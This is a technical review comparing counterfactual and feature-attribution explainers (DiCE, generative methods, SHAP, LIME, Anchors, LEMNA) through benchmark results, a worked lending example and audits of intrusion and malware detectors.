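| Bank marketing, C-CHVAE | 0.989 | 81.6% | 35.7% | 0.778 | 0.309 |
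| Bank marketing, DiCE | 7.117 | 78.7% | 10.6% | 0.839 | 0.323 |
| Credit default, DiCoFlex | 0.459 | 83.1% | 41.9% | 0.038 | 62.427 |
| Credit default, C-CHVAE | 0.679 | 83.2% | 46.3% | 0.047 | 53.706 |
| Credit default, DiCE | 1.039 | 69.2% | 26.3% | 0.373 | 51.184 |
| Give Me Some Credit, DiCoFlex | 0.690 | 76.5% | 75.5% | 0.861 | 15.667 |
| Give Me Some Credit, C-CHVAE | 0.389 | 76.2% | 75.6% | 0.564 | 9.761 |
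| Give Me Some Credit, DiCE | 3.478 | 69.9% | 75.3% | 0.399 | 9.184 |

DiCE's numerical changes were 2 to 10 times as large as DiCoFlex's. Its counterfactuals were the least plausible on three of the four data sets but the most plausible on Give Me Some Credit, even though the plausibility score favors DiCoFlex. DiCE changed the fewest categorical features on every data set except Adult, although the margin on Give Me Some Credit was tiny.

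The set-up may have pushed DiCE's counterfactuals away from the input. Because DiCE rewards variety, a set of up to 100 has to spread out more than a set of four or five, and a random ten from the larger set will include some distant ones.

Some generators did much worse than DiCE on validity. REVISE, which follows the classifier's gradient through an autoencoder's latent space, returned valid counterfactuals for 17% of inputs on credit default and 23% on bank marketing. TABCF, another autoencoder method, did so for 13% on Give Me Some Credit. Both methods return one counterfactual per input, so there was no larger set to pick valid ones from.

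The run times in these tests are a poor guide to what a user would experience. DiCoFlex took 0.12 seconds to produce one counterfactual for each of 100 inputs, while DiCE and REVISE each took more than 1,000 seconds. But in the TDCE tests, REVISE needed only about one second per 100 inputs, and DiCE took less than a second per input in the unconstrained ReasonX tests. A trained generator that needs only one pass is probably faster than a search, but a 10,000-fold difference may be due more to the software than to the methods.

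Jiang and colleagues compared LAPACE with DiCE and four other methods on credit, wine, income and rearrest data. For each data set they explained a random forest and a neural network, using 100 inputs per test and repeating each test five times. DiCE was the only method that sometimes failed to find a valid counterfactual. LAPACE's counterfactuals had the best outlier scores on every data set and classifier. On the credit and wine data, which are purely numerical, DiCE was competitive on proximity and produced more diverse counterfactuals than LAPACE. On the two mixed data sets, LAPACE's counterfactuals were more diverse.

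Two methods that rely on nearby training rows with the target label produced the closest counterfactuals in that comparison, and one of them was also the fastest of all. Finding a close and realistic counterfactual may therefore not require a generator, although showing a refused applicant another customer's data raises a privacy problem.

A larger benchmark, *CEL* (Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues, July 2026), covered 14 methods and 18 data sets, with the same data splits, classifiers and measures for every method. Its classification results are averages over logistic regression and a small neural network. Among the seven methods that explain single predictions, DiCE changed the fewest features. C-CHVAE and PPCEF, a method based on a normalizing flow, produced counterfactuals that were almost always valid and lay in dense regions of the data, while DiCE's lay in less dense regions. CADEX,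 which makes constrained adversarial changes, produced the counterfactuals closest to the original inputs, followed by PPCEF and C-CHVAE.

CEL measures density with the same kind of flow that PPCEF uses, and two people worked on both. Both facts weaken the evidence for PPCEF more than for C-CHVAE, which uses an autoencoder. C-CHVAE's good result also agrees with the DiCoFlex tests, where its counterfactuals were more plausible than DiCE's on three of the four data sets in the table.

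DiCE's lead on sparsity has limits too. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) compares DiCE with explanations derived by formal reasoning about the model. On 20 of 21 data sets for tree ensembles and 17 of 21 for neural networks, the formal explanations changed no more features than DiCE's counterfactuals in at least half of the cases. DiCE still did better than Wachter's method.

### Repairing DiCE's counterfactuals with rules

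A density score does not show what makes a counterfactual unrealistic. *Realistic Counterfactual Explanations via Denial Constraints* (Asael, Deutch and colleagues, 2026) instead uses explicit rules called denial constraints. Each forbids a combination of values, such as a doctorate and an age under 17. Software can mine these rules from a data set. Some rules compare two rows. For example, a condo with more bedrooms and more bathrooms than another must not have less floor space.

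Between 55.9% and 100% of DiCE's counterfactuals broke at least one rule, depending on the data set. Asael and colleagues repaired them with a method that moves each counterfactual to a nearby row that obeys the rules and checks the label again. If the label has flipped back, the method runs DiCE from the new row and repeats the process. None of the final counterfactuals broke a rule. On most of the four data sets, proximity got worse by less than 10% and diversity by about 3%.

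So a DiCE user can make counterfactuals much more realistic without training a generator, but the repair can take a lot of computation. A direct solution took more than 18,000 seconds to repair one counterfactual on census data. The optimised version was up to 63 times faster, which could still mean several minutes.

Rules mined from a small sample can also exclude unusual but possible cases and allow implausible ones. In one worked example with New York property data, the rules exclude a one-bedroom condo of 1,750 square feet because the sample contains a two-bedroom condo of 1,400 square feet with more bathrooms, but they allow a one-bedroom condo with three bathrooms.

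### Tests on images

Two sets of image tests from 2025 compare generators with one another and do not include DiCE. Bender and colleagues tested their method, SCE, against three diffusion methods, ACE, DiME and FastDiME. They measured how often each method flipped the classifier's label. Then they trained a new network to imitate the classifier and checked how many of the successful counterfactuals also flipped the new network's label. A change that works only on the original network probably depends on quirks of that network's weights.

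In each table cell, the first figure is the share of images whose label flipped, and the second is the share of those flips that also worked on the copy.

| Task | ACE | DiME | FastDiME | SCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling faces | 99.0% / 98.0% | 100% / 91.0% | 100% / 78.0% | 81.0% / 92.6% |
| Blond hair | 51.0% / 80.4% | 92.0% / 64.1% | 75.0% / 52.3% | 91.0% / 97.8% |
| Smiling faces with a copyright tag | 34.0% / 55.9% | 88.5% / 12.4% | 57.5% / 14.8% | 94.0% / 100% |
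| Artificial squares | 3.4% / 100% | 31.9% / 28.4% | 24.0% / 36.7% | 100% / 96.1% |
| Tissue samples | 56.5% / 29.2% | 93.0% / 44.6% | 77.5% / 60.0% | 53.0% / 100% |

Validity can be misleading, as the third row shows. DiME flipped the label of 88.5% of the images, but only 12.4% of these flips carried over to the copy, or about 11% of all the images. ACE did best on ordinary smiling faces, where 97% of its counterfactuals passed both tests, compared with 75% for SCE. SCE has an advantage in the second test because its search on a smoothed copy of the classifier already favors changes that carry over to a copy.

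In three of the tasks, the copyright tag, the background of the squares or the hospital that supplied the tissue correlates with the label in the training images, and the classifier learns to rely on it. Bender and colleagues gave the counterfactuals to a simulated user who knows the right answers and corrects the training data accordingly. They then retrained the classifier and tested it on images without the false correlation. Retraining with SCE's counterfactuals removed 70% of the errors for the tag, 93% for the squares and 22% for the tissue samples, compared with at best 38%, 9% and 16% for the other methods. A real user who does not already know the right answers might gain less.

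Cao and colleagues tested LeapFactual on handwritten digits against two other methods that use a generative model. One follows the classifier's gradients through a latent space, and the other generates an image directly from the target label. Counterfactuals had the target label in 82.8% of cases for the gradient method, 94.2% for direct generation and 98.7% for LeapFactual. LeapFactual also preserved the handwriting better, changing the area of the digit by 17% on average, compared with about 25% for each of the other two.

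LeapFactual also uses counterfactuals as extra training data for a galaxy classifier. With a fifth of the real training images, the classifier was 81.1% accurate. Adding ordinary counterfactuals with their target labels lowered accuracy to 79.7%, while adding counterfactuals from LeapFactual's second stage, which continues past the classifier's boundary, raised it to 82.4%. Training on all the real images gave 85.3%. An ordinary counterfactual often does not belong to the class the classifier assigns it, which makes it a poor training example, though it may still be a good explanation of the classifier.

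### Three objections to generators

Critics can object that a generator makes changes the classifier doesn't use. In the TDCE tests, for example, the classifier for Lending Club loans relied mainly on the applicant's credit score and less on the length of the loan. The other methods tended to leave the length alone, but TDCE changed it too, so that loan lengths among its counterfactuals followed the pattern of the target class. Zhang and colleagues count this as an advantage, and TDCE scores better for it on one of their measures. But an applicant who sees a different loan length in the counterfactual could wrongly conclude that the length was a reason for the refusal.

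Extra changes of this kind are sometimes necessary to make a profile possible. If a counterfactual adds a university degree, it may have to raise the person's age, even if the classifier ignores age. A user can find many of the extra changes by undoing them one at a time and sending each version to the classifier. If the label stays flipped, that change was not needed to flip it. The check can mislead when either of two changes would flip the label on its own, because undoing just one then has no effect.

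For images, there is evidence that a generator helps more than it misleads. When Bender and colleagues removed the diffusion model from SCE in the test with squares, the share of flips that worked on the copy fell from 96% to 41%, and the share of errors removed fell from 93% to 33%.

A generator can also hide a model's flaws on inputs unlike the training data. Suppose a loan model approves anyone who enters an age of 130. A good generator will never propose that age, but a fraudster could type it into the form. DiCE could find the flaw if the user allowed a wide enough range of ages. Leaving such cases out does not harm an honest applicant, but an auditor should also run a search without a generator, because an audit is meant to find such flaws.

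Generators can also miss flaws within the data. The classifier for the squares relied on the background, so most counterfactuals should have changed it. Bender and colleagues divided the actual rate of background changes by the rate they expected. The result was 0% for DiME, 7% for FastDiME, 37% for ACE and 104% for SCE. All four use a diffusion model, so the search procedure must account for much of the difference.

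The remaining objection concerns people who are rare in the training data. Suppose one group makes up 99% of the data and another 1%, and the rows within each group are equally spread out. A typical member of the small group then has a log density $\log 99\approx4.6$ lower than a typical member of the large group. A method that maximises density can gain this difference by changing the person's group, unless the user fixes that feature. Even if the feature is fixed, the generator has seen few examples of people in the small group who got the desired outcome. C-VCE showed a similar problem in its beard test, where it hardly ever produced a bearded woman.

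LOF is less biased against small groups because it compares a point with its own neighbours. Researchers could also report validity and plausibility separately for each group, since an average can hide a complete failure on 1% of people. Cao and colleagues suggest using LeapFactual's second-stage counterfactuals as extra training data for rare classes. Their galaxy experiment did not test this, and they list unbalanced data as future work. DiCE avoids the generator's bias, but the classifier may still be unreliable for groups that are rare in its training data.

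### Plausible profiles and possible actions

A person may be unable to reach a plausible profile, as CounteRGAN's rearrest example showed. *PAR* lists actionability and causality as requirements separate from plausibility. Actionability means that fixed features keep their values and the others change only in possible directions, so age, for example, can only go up.

DiCE keeps fixed features exactly as they are, whereas DiCoFlex only discourages changes to them. On the Adult dataset, setting age as fixed in DiCoFlex reduced the share of counterfactuals that noticeably changed age from 83% to 7%. Setting race as fixed reduced the share that changed race from 17% to 5%.

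Fixing a feature can also make a counterfactual harder to find. In the TDCE tests on Give Me Some Credit, fixing one feature lowered C-CHVAE's validity from 77% to 52% and TDCE's from 99% to 94%. *Actionable and diverse counterfactual explanations incorporating domain knowledge and plausibility constraints* (2025) adds that most methods that address plausibility depend entirely on patterns in the data and do not let experts enter their own constraints.

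Those patterns do not show what will happen when a person acts. Suppose a bank approves applicants whose income and savings add up to at least 95 (in thousands of pounds). An applicant has an income of 30 and savings of 50. A counterfactual that changes only income would ask for 45. But suppose that a higher income also leads people to save more, according to

$$\text{savings}=2\times\text{income}+u,$$

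where $u$ stands for everything else that affects this person's savings. From the applicant's current figures, $u=50-60=-10$. If income rises to 35, savings eventually rise to $2\times35-10=60$, and the total reaches 95. The applicant needs a raise of 5, not 15.

This calculation requires knowing that income affects savings, how strong the effect is, and that $u$ stays the same when income changes. Neither DiCE nor an ordinary generator has this information. A generator trained on bank records would learn that income and savings rise together, but that pattern would not show whether a raise increases savings or whether people with wealthy parents have more of both. Jiang and colleagues describe their work as causality-agnostic and leave causal constraints to later research. PAR accepts known causal relations as rules and gives zero probability to changes that break them, but the user has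 to supply the relations.

The bank may also retrain its model while an applicant is acting on a counterfactual. Jiang and colleagues tested their counterfactuals on 20 retrained classifiers. The end points of LAPACE's paths, which are typical members of the target class, were valid on all 20. The first points to flip the label were valid less often, so an applicant who needs a year to save may be better off aiming beyond the nearest counterfactual.

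In security, the altered input has to work as well as look realistic. A counterfactual for a malicious PDF may be only a list of feature values, and no readable file may have those values. A high density does not guarantee that the file will work, since one broken dependency can ruin a file while its features remain close to those of real files. An analyst would have to build the file and open it, and for malware also check that the harmful behaviour remains. For network traffic, denial constraints could forbid some illegal combinations, such as a UDP packet with a TCP flag. Asael and colleagues took the idea of using such constraints from research on adversarial attacks.

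## What does each method say about the same decision?

This example uses an invented lender so that the differences between the methods are easy to calculate by hand. The lender's model approves applicants who have either both a steady income and savings, or a guarantor, a person who promises to repay the loan if the applicant doesn't. One applicant has a steady income but no savings or guarantor, so the model rejects the application.

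| Income | Savings | Guarantor | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | 0 |
| no | no | yes | 1 |
| no | yes | no | 0 |
| no | yes | yes | 1 |
| **yes** | **no** | **no** | **0** |
| yes | no | yes | 1 |
| yes | yes | no | 1 |
| yes | yes | yes | 1 |

The applicant's row is in bold. We first assume that every explainer tests the model on all eight combinations equally often, so there is no sampling error and any disagreement comes from the methods themselves.

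### SHAP

The model approves five of the eight combinations, so SHAP starts from a base rate of 5/8. It then computes the average output when some features keep the applicant's values and the others vary.

| Features that keep the applicant's values | Average output |
|---|---|
| None | 5/8 |
| Income | 3/4 |
| No savings | 1/2 |
| No guarantor | 1/4 |
| Income, no savings | 1/2 |
| Income, no guarantor | 1/2 |
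| No savings, no guarantor | 0 |
| All three | 0 |

With three features, the Shapley formula gives a weight of 1/3 to a feature's contribution when it comes first, 1/6 to each of the two cases where it comes second, and 1/3 when it comes last:

$$\phi_{\text{income}}=\tfrac13\left(\tfrac34-\tfrac58\right)+\tfrac16\left(\tfrac12-\tfrac12\right)+\tfrac16\left(\tfrac12-\tfrac14\right)+\tfrac13(0-0)=+\tfrac{2}{24}$$

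$$\phi_{\text{savings}}=\tfrac13\left(\tfrac12-\tfrac58\right)+\tfrac16\left(\tfrac12-\tfrac34\right)+\tfrac16\left(0-\tfrac14\right)+\tfrac13\left(0-\tfrac12\right)=-\tfrac{7}{24}$$

$$\phi_{\text{guarantor}}=\tfrac13\left(\tfrac14-\tfrac58\right)+\tfrac16\left(\tfrac12-\tfrac34\right)+\tfrac16\left(0-\tfrac12\right)+\tfrac13\left(0-\tfrac12\right)=-\tfrac{10}{24}$$

The three values add up to −15/24, which takes the base rate of 5/8 down to the output of 0.

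Income gets a positive value because people with an income do better on average. But it made no difference to this refusal, since the model refuses everyone who has neither savings nor a guarantor. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, call a feature irrelevant to a prediction if it belongs to no minimal set of features that guarantees the prediction. They proved that for any number of features, three or more, there are yes-or-no models in which an irrelevant feature gets a nonzero Shapley value. The lender's model is of the kind they construct. In one of their four-feature examples, the irrelevant feature has the largest value, 0.17, and the three relevant ones have −0.12 each. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) reports similar problems in regression models and differentiable models.

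The value +2/24 is correct as a comparison with the average applicant. It is a flaw if the reader takes it to mean that the feature helped decide this case.

The values also don't reveal whether savings would be enough for approval. Suppose a second lender calculates the score

$$g=-\tfrac16+\tfrac16\,\text{income}+\tfrac{7}{12}\,\text{savings}+\tfrac56\,\text{guarantor}$$

and approves scores of at least 0.6. The applicant's score is 0, the average score is 5/8, and the SHAP values for the score are exactly the same as before. But adding savings raises the score only to 0.58, so the second lender would still refuse. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) proves a general result of this kind: for SHAP and related methods, models that behave very differently near an input can receive the same attribution.

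### LIME

When LIME weights all eight combinations equally, each coefficient is the model's average output with a feature minus its average output without it. The model approves 3/4 of the combinations with an income and 1/2 of those without, a difference of 1/4. The figures for savings are the same. For a guarantor they are 1 and 1/4, a difference of 3/4. The applicant has an income but lacks the other two, so the weights are +1/4 for income, −1/4 for no savings and −3/4 for no guarantor.

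LIME's linear model predicts 1/4 for the applicant, although the true output is 0. It also predicts that savings would raise the output to 1/2, when they would in fact raise it to 1.

LIME and SHAP use different scales here. LIME compares having a feature with not having it, while SHAP compares the applicant's value with the average, which is halfway between the two. Halving LIME's weights gives +3/24, −3/24 and −9/24, which together lower the base rate only to 1/4. SHAP must also distribute the remaining −6/24, and assigns −1/24 to income, −4/24 to savings and −1/24 to the guarantor. Savings therefore look more important in SHAP than in LIME.

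LIME normally gives closer copies more weight. If distance is measured in a straight line between the on/off descriptions, each changed feature multiplies a copy's weight by the same factor.

| Factor for each changed feature | Income | No savings | No guarantor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (equal weights) | +1/4 | −1/4 | −3/4 |
| 1/3 | +3/16 | −9/16 | −13/16 |
| Almost 0 | almost 0 | almost −1 | almost −1 |

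The factor of 1/3 corresponds to a kernel width of about 0.95. With a very narrow kernel, only the applicant and the three combinations one change away matter. LIME then assigns equal importance to savings and a guarantor, and none to income. So depending on the kernel width, LIME can assign the guarantor three times as much importance as savings or the same amount.

### Anchors

Anchors starts with the empty rule, which has a precision of 3/8 because the model refuses three of the eight combinations. It then tries the applicant's features one at a time. "Income" has a precision of 1/4, "no savings" 1/2 and "no guarantor" 3/4. None reaches the usual threshold of 0.95, so the search adds a second condition. "No savings, no guarantor" has a precision of 1 and applies to two of the eight combinations, so its coverage is 1/4. The other two pairs each have a precision of 1/2.

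The rule leaves out income, which is irrelevant to the refusal. However, at a precision threshold of 0.7, Anchors would accept "no guarantor" alone, because that rule is precise enough and has a coverage of 1/2. The explanation would then omit savings.

LIME's equal-weight coefficients can also be calculated from these precisions. Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*, point out that a linear regression of this kind estimates how much more often an outcome occurs with one value of a feature than with another. The model refuses 3/4 of people without a guarantor and none of those with one, so LIME's coefficient for having no guarantor is 3/4. It refuses 1/2 of people without savings and 1/4 of those with them, so the coefficient for having no savings is 1/4. Anchors doesn't use these differences, only whether the first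 rate in each pair is high enough to meet its precision threshold.

An anchor does not divide its precision between its conditions, so Sarpong and Commey treat Anchors as a boundary case among attribution methods. *Formal feature attribution* does turn such rules into a score for each feature. *A Formal Framework for the Explanation of Finite Automata Decisions* (2026) describes this score as the share of all minimal sufficient sets that contain the feature. This applicant has only one such set, made up of savings and the guarantor, so those two features each score 1 and income scores 0.

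### LEMNA

Guo and colleagues make LEMNA's copies by setting some of the input's features to zero. Income is the applicant's only nonzero feature, and the model refuses the applicant with or without it. Every copy therefore gets an output of 0, and a component with no weight on any feature fits perfectly. Because that fit explains nothing, this example assumes that LEMNA uses the eight combinations instead, with two components and a fused-lasso limit too loose to affect the fit.

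One component can be "output equals guarantor", with coefficients (0, 0, 1) for income, savings and guarantor. It fits seven of the eight rows. The exception is the person with an income and savings but no guarantor, whom the second component has to fit. Two simple choices do so equally well:

- **"Output equals income", (1, 0, 0).** This component wrongly predicts an approval for the applicant, so LEMNA picks the guarantor component and gives savings no weight.
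- **"Output equals savings", (0, 1, 0).** Both components now predict exactly 0 for the applicant, so the fit at that point gives no reason to prefer either. If the software picks the component that fits more rows, it again returns the guarantor alone.

In both cases the mixture fits all eight rows without error. Yet the explanation can omit savings, which would have changed the decision.

LEMNA's components have no constant term. If the software added one, the mixture could also fit every row without using any feature, by using the constant 0 for the three refusals and 1 for the five approvals. A close fit therefore doesn't show which explanation is right.

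### DiCE

Either of two single changes, adding savings or adding a guarantor, would get the applicant approved. But when a user asks for two counterfactuals, DiCE at its 2019 settings scores a different pair higher than these two because it also rewards variety.

A yes-or-no rule has no gradient to follow, but only five combinations lead to approval, so it is easy to compare all ten pairs. The prediction loss is zero for each of them if an approval clears DiCE's margin. Mothilal and colleagues used weights of 0.5 for distance and 1 for diversity. If distance is the share of features that change, the two single changes are each 1/3 away from the applicant and 2/3 away from each other. Their objective is

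$$0.5\times\tfrac13-\left(1-\frac{1}{(1+\frac23)^2}\right)\approx-0.47.$$

The alternative is to add savings in one counterfactual and, in the other, to add a guarantor and lose the income. These are 1/3 and 2/3 away from the applicant, and they differ from each other in all three features:

$$0.5\times\tfrac12-\left(1-\frac{1}{(1+1)^2}\right)=-0.50.$$

Lower is better, so DiCE chooses the second pair, even though it includes giving up an income, which nobody should do to get a loan. If the user keeps income fixed, DiCE returns the two single changes. Raising the distance weight above 0.66 has the same effect.

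Any set of features that guarantees the refusal must include at least one feature from every set of changes that could reverse it. Changing savings alone can reverse the refusal, and so can adding a guarantor, so the anchor must include both.

In this example, SHAP and equal-weight LIME both give the guarantor the largest weight, but the applicant can get a different outcome without one by saving. Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues found the same thing in real data. On two data sets, about income and German credit applicants, they could generate more counterfactuals by changing features outside the top three of LIME or SHAP than by changing any of the top three. On hospital data with more than 200 features, changing LIME's third most important feature gave more valid counterfactuals than changing its first. In that data, DiCE ranked triage features highest, LIME the patient's main complaint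 and SHAP demographic features. *A unified framework for evaluating the robustness of machine-learning interpretability* (2026) also found cases where the order of features in LIME or SHAP differed from their order by necessity or sufficiency.

A counterfactual also shows how much an input would have to change to alter the decision, which a weight does not. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) explains a decision tree's refusal of a credit applicant. LIME gave the requested credit amount a weight of 0.0614. The counterfactual showed that the tree would have approved the applicant if they had asked for 38 more, a strange result that they could use to contest the decision.

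### When two of the combinations never occur

Now suppose the lender accepts guarantors only for applicants without a steady income. Nobody in its records has both a steady income and a guarantor, so only six of the eight combinations occur. The model is unchanged and would still approve someone with both.

A generator that has learned the six real combinations perfectly offers adding savings as its only single change. DiCE with income fixed also offers adding a guarantor, which the lender would not accept. Both combinations in the odd pair that DiCE chose when income could vary are real, but one requires the applicant to lose their income.

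The anchor "no savings, no guarantor" still has a precision of 1. It now applies to two of six combinations, so its coverage rises to 1/3. If Anchors uses only real combinations, "income, no savings" also reaches a precision of 1, because the applicant is the only real person it describes. Its coverage is 1/6, so Anchors would still choose the first rule. The two rules give different reasons for the same refusal. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) points out that anchors and counterfactuals are not always unique, while SHAP's exact values are.

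But Ribeiro and colleagues fill in the features outside a rule with values from a random real row. Two of the six rows have a guarantor, so a third of the copies for "income, no savings" combine an income with a guarantor. The model approves those copies, and the rule's precision falls to 2/3.

SHAP's values are unique only once the user has decided how to fill in missing features. The table uses a common denominator of 72.

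| How SHAP fills in the missing features | Base rate | Income | Savings | Guarantor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From all eight combinations | 45/72 | +6/72 | −21/72 | −30/72 |
| From any of the six real rows | 36/72 | +8/72 | −22/72 | −22/72 |
| Only from real rows that match the known features | 36/72 | −1/72 | −25/72 | −10/72 |

The middle row is the usual method, with the six real combinations as background data. It mixes in people who have both an income and a guarantor, and it ranks savings and the guarantor equally. The last row leaves such people out. Once the applicant's income and lack of savings are fixed, a guarantor is no longer possible and the average output is already 0. SHAP then attributes two and a half times as much of the result to savings as to the missing guarantor.

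### Which question each output answers

*Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences* (2021) sorts explainers by the questions users ask. It suggests LIME, SHAP and Anchors for "why", DiCE for how to get a different prediction, and Anchors again for how to keep the current one. The lending example shows further differences among the "why" methods. Unless the table states otherwise, the outputs are for all eight combinations.

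| Method | Output for the refused applicant | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | Income +2/24, savings −7/24, guarantor −10/24 | How much did each feature move the output away from the average? |
| LIME, equal weights | Income +1/4, savings −1/4, guarantor −3/4 | How much does each feature count in the linear model that best fits the copies? |
| Anchors | No savings and no guarantor | Which conditions almost always lead to a refusal? |
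| LEMNA, two components | Guarantor only, in some of the perfect fits | Which features count most in the linear component that fits this applicant? |
| DiCE, income fixed | Add savings, or add a guarantor | Which different changes would lead to approval? |
| Generative counterfactual, six real combinations | Add savings | Which nearby profile that resembles real data would get approval? |

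## What happens when an explainer tests the model on unrealistic inputs?

LIME, KernelSHAP, Anchors and LEMNA all explain a classifier's prediction using its outputs on altered copies of the input, and some of these copies could never occur. In network traffic, for example, only TCP connections have SYN flags, which mark the start of a connection. An explainer that changes fields separately can produce a connection that has a SYN flag but uses UDP, a different protocol. The training data contain no such connection, so the classifier's output for it may be largely arbitrary, but the explainer still bases its explanation partly on that output.

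Suppose a network has three equally common kinds of traffic: TCP with a SYN flag, TCP without one, and UDP without one. Detector A raises an alarm if a connection uses TCP and has the flag. Detector B only checks for the flag. The two detectors agree on all traffic that can occur, and differ only on the impossible UDP connection with a SYN flag. Their explanations for a TCP connection with the flag are nevertheless different:

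| Method | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP, the three real kinds as background | Protocol 1/6, flag 1/2 | Protocol 0, flag 2/3 |
| LIME, all four combinations weighted equally | Protocol 1/2, flag 1/2 | Protocol 0, flag 1 |
| Anchors | TCP and SYN flag | SYN flag |

LEMNA, which sets fields to zero, has the same problem if the data record UDP as 0.

Explainers often test models on unrealistic inputs in practice. *A study of data and label shift in the LIME framework* (2019) compared LIME's samples with the training data using a statistical test and found that they differed significantly. El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues (2026) point out in *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* that developers can mislead LIME and SHAP by building models that behave differently on unrealistic inputs than on real ones.

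### Repairing the samples for intrusion detectors

El-Mahmoud and colleagues prove that if two models agree on all permitted inputs, an explainer that tests only those inputs gives both the same explanation. When the explainer runs on detectors A and B with the same random seed, it sends both the same first input and gets the same output, so its next step is the same, and so on until the end. For white-box methods, the models must also agree on the gradients or other internal values the explainer uses.

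To see how much this matters in practice, El-Mahmoud and colleagues audited explanations of intrusion detectors in November 2026. They used four public data sets and trained a neural network, a random forest and boosted trees on each. Their modified LIME makes a sample in three steps:

1. Draw a protocol at random, as often as it occurs in the training data.
2. Draw each categorical field from training records with that protocol, and add random noise to the numerical fields.
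3. Repair any values that break the rules.

The classifier receives only repaired samples. The repair prevents negative durations and packet counts and restores the order of related statistics, so that the longest packet is at least as long as the average one. It also sets TCP-only flags to zero for other protocols and recalculates fields that depend on others, such as the range of packet lengths.

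They measured fidelity by replacing the top-ranked features with their average values and recording how far the score for the true class fell. The table gives the correlation between these falls and the sizes of the attributions. A positive value means that features with larger attributions tended to cause larger falls. Stability is again the overlap between the lists from repeated runs, where 1 means the lists are identical.

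| Classifier and data | Correlation, standard LIME | Correlation, modified LIME | Stability, standard LIME | Stability, modified LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, NSL-KDD | −0.05 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.52 |
| Neural network, CIC-IDS-2017 | 0.50 | −0.05 | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| Neural network, UNSW-NB15 | 0.19 | −0.14 | 1.00 | 0.48 |
| Neural network, CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | 0.49 | −0.30 | 1.00 | 0.39 |
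| Random forest, NSL-KDD | 0.18 | 0.66 | 0.23 | 0.74 |
| Random forest, CIC-IDS-2017 | 0.31 | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.67 |
| Random forest, UNSW-NB15 | 0.66 | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| Random forest, CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| Boosted trees, NSL-KDD | 0.14 | 0.38 | 0.15 | 0.62 |
| Boosted trees, CIC-IDS-2017 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| Boosted trees, UNSW-NB15 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.43 |
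| Boosted trees, CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | 0.31 | −0.07 | 1.00 | 0.60 |

The correlation changed sign in 5 of the 12 comparisons, four times from positive to negative and once the other way. LIME's average fell from 0.28 to −0.07 for the neural networks and rose from 0.38 to 0.49 for the random forests. The modified samples changed LIME's results but did not make them consistently better or worse.

The effect on stability was also mixed. In six cases, standard LIME returned the same top features every time and the modified version did not. In the other six, the modified version was more stable. Perfect stability is not always a good sign, because an explainer can also return the same features when almost none of its samples change class, a problem Warnecke and colleagues found in 2019. The audit does not report how the classifiers' outputs varied across LIME's samples, so it cannot show whether this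 happened here.

SHAP's average correlation hardly changed for the neural networks, from 0.63 to 0.62, and rose from 0.58 to 0.71 for the boosted trees. But this is weak evidence that SHAP handles unrealistic copies well, because El-Mahmoud and colleagues do not report which version of the modified SHAP produced these figures. KernelSHAP uses harmless traffic as its background and repairs the copies, while the faster versions for trees and neural networks change only the background.

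The modified LIME changed both the sampling and the repair, so it is unclear which change affected its results. The fidelity test can also create impossible inputs, because it replaces a feature with its average. If 30% of connections have a SYN flag, the test gives a connection a flag value of 0.3. A negative correlation could therefore come from a poor explanation or from the classifier's odd behaviour on these inputs.

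One way to avoid this is to remove the top-ranked features from the training data as well and train a new classifier, so that inputs without those features are no longer unusual. Sarpong and Commey consider this one of the more defensible tests of fidelity, but it requires training a new classifier for every set of features.

Repaired samples can still be unrealistic. A connection may obey every rule but combine values that never occur together, and there may be no sequence of packets that would produce it. The modified LIME also took about 1.7 seconds per explanation instead of about 0.1.

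### SHAP as the only explanation of a malware detector

A Windows malware detector may use counts of each byte value in a file, the randomness of its bytes, the text it contains and the system functions it imports. Malware authors often pack (compress or encrypt) their programs, which can change all these features at once. If SHAP takes some features from one file and the rest from another, the combination may describe a program that nobody could build.

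In September 2026, Mohseni, Raff and Gaur examined this problem in *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?* They trained two kinds of boosted trees, LightGBM and XGBoost, as malware detectors on three data sets (EMBER-2018, EMBER-2024 and BODMAS). The detectors were accurate, each scoring a random malicious file above a random harmless one between 95.3% and 99.6% of the time.

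In all three data sets, the groups of features depended on one another. In EMBER-2018 and BODMAS, the byte counts, text and randomness measures were correlated. In EMBER-2024, some groups, such as the file header and the imports, carried extra information about the label only when combined. Interventional SHAP, the usual version, ignores these dependencies, and Mohseni and colleagues prove that its copies therefore follow a different distribution from real files. They did not measure how much this changed SHAP's values.

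Conditional SHAP avoids these copies by filling in missing features only from cases that match the known features, as in the last row of the SHAP table for the lending example. For detectors A and B, it never tests a UDP connection with a SYN flag, so it gives both the same explanation, 1/12 for the protocol and 7/12 for the flag. The protocol gets credit even for detector B, which doesn't use it, because knowing that a connection uses TCP raises the chance of a SYN flag from 1/3 to 1/2.

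Mohseni and colleagues prove that conditional SHAP gives credit to a feature the model doesn't use whenever knowing that feature's value changes the model's expected output. The credit can even change sign between datasets. If a malware detector ignores a feature that tends to accompany suspicious values in one collection of files and harmless values in another, conditional SHAP can count that feature as evidence of malware in the first collection and against malware in the second, even though the detector is the same.

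Credit also shrinks when several features carry the same information. Suppose $m$ features each reveal whether a file is packed, and the detector uses only one of them. SHAP adds the features in random order, and the first one added gets all the credit because it already reveals whether the file is packed. Each feature comes first equally often, so each gets $1/m$ of the credit, including the one the detector uses.

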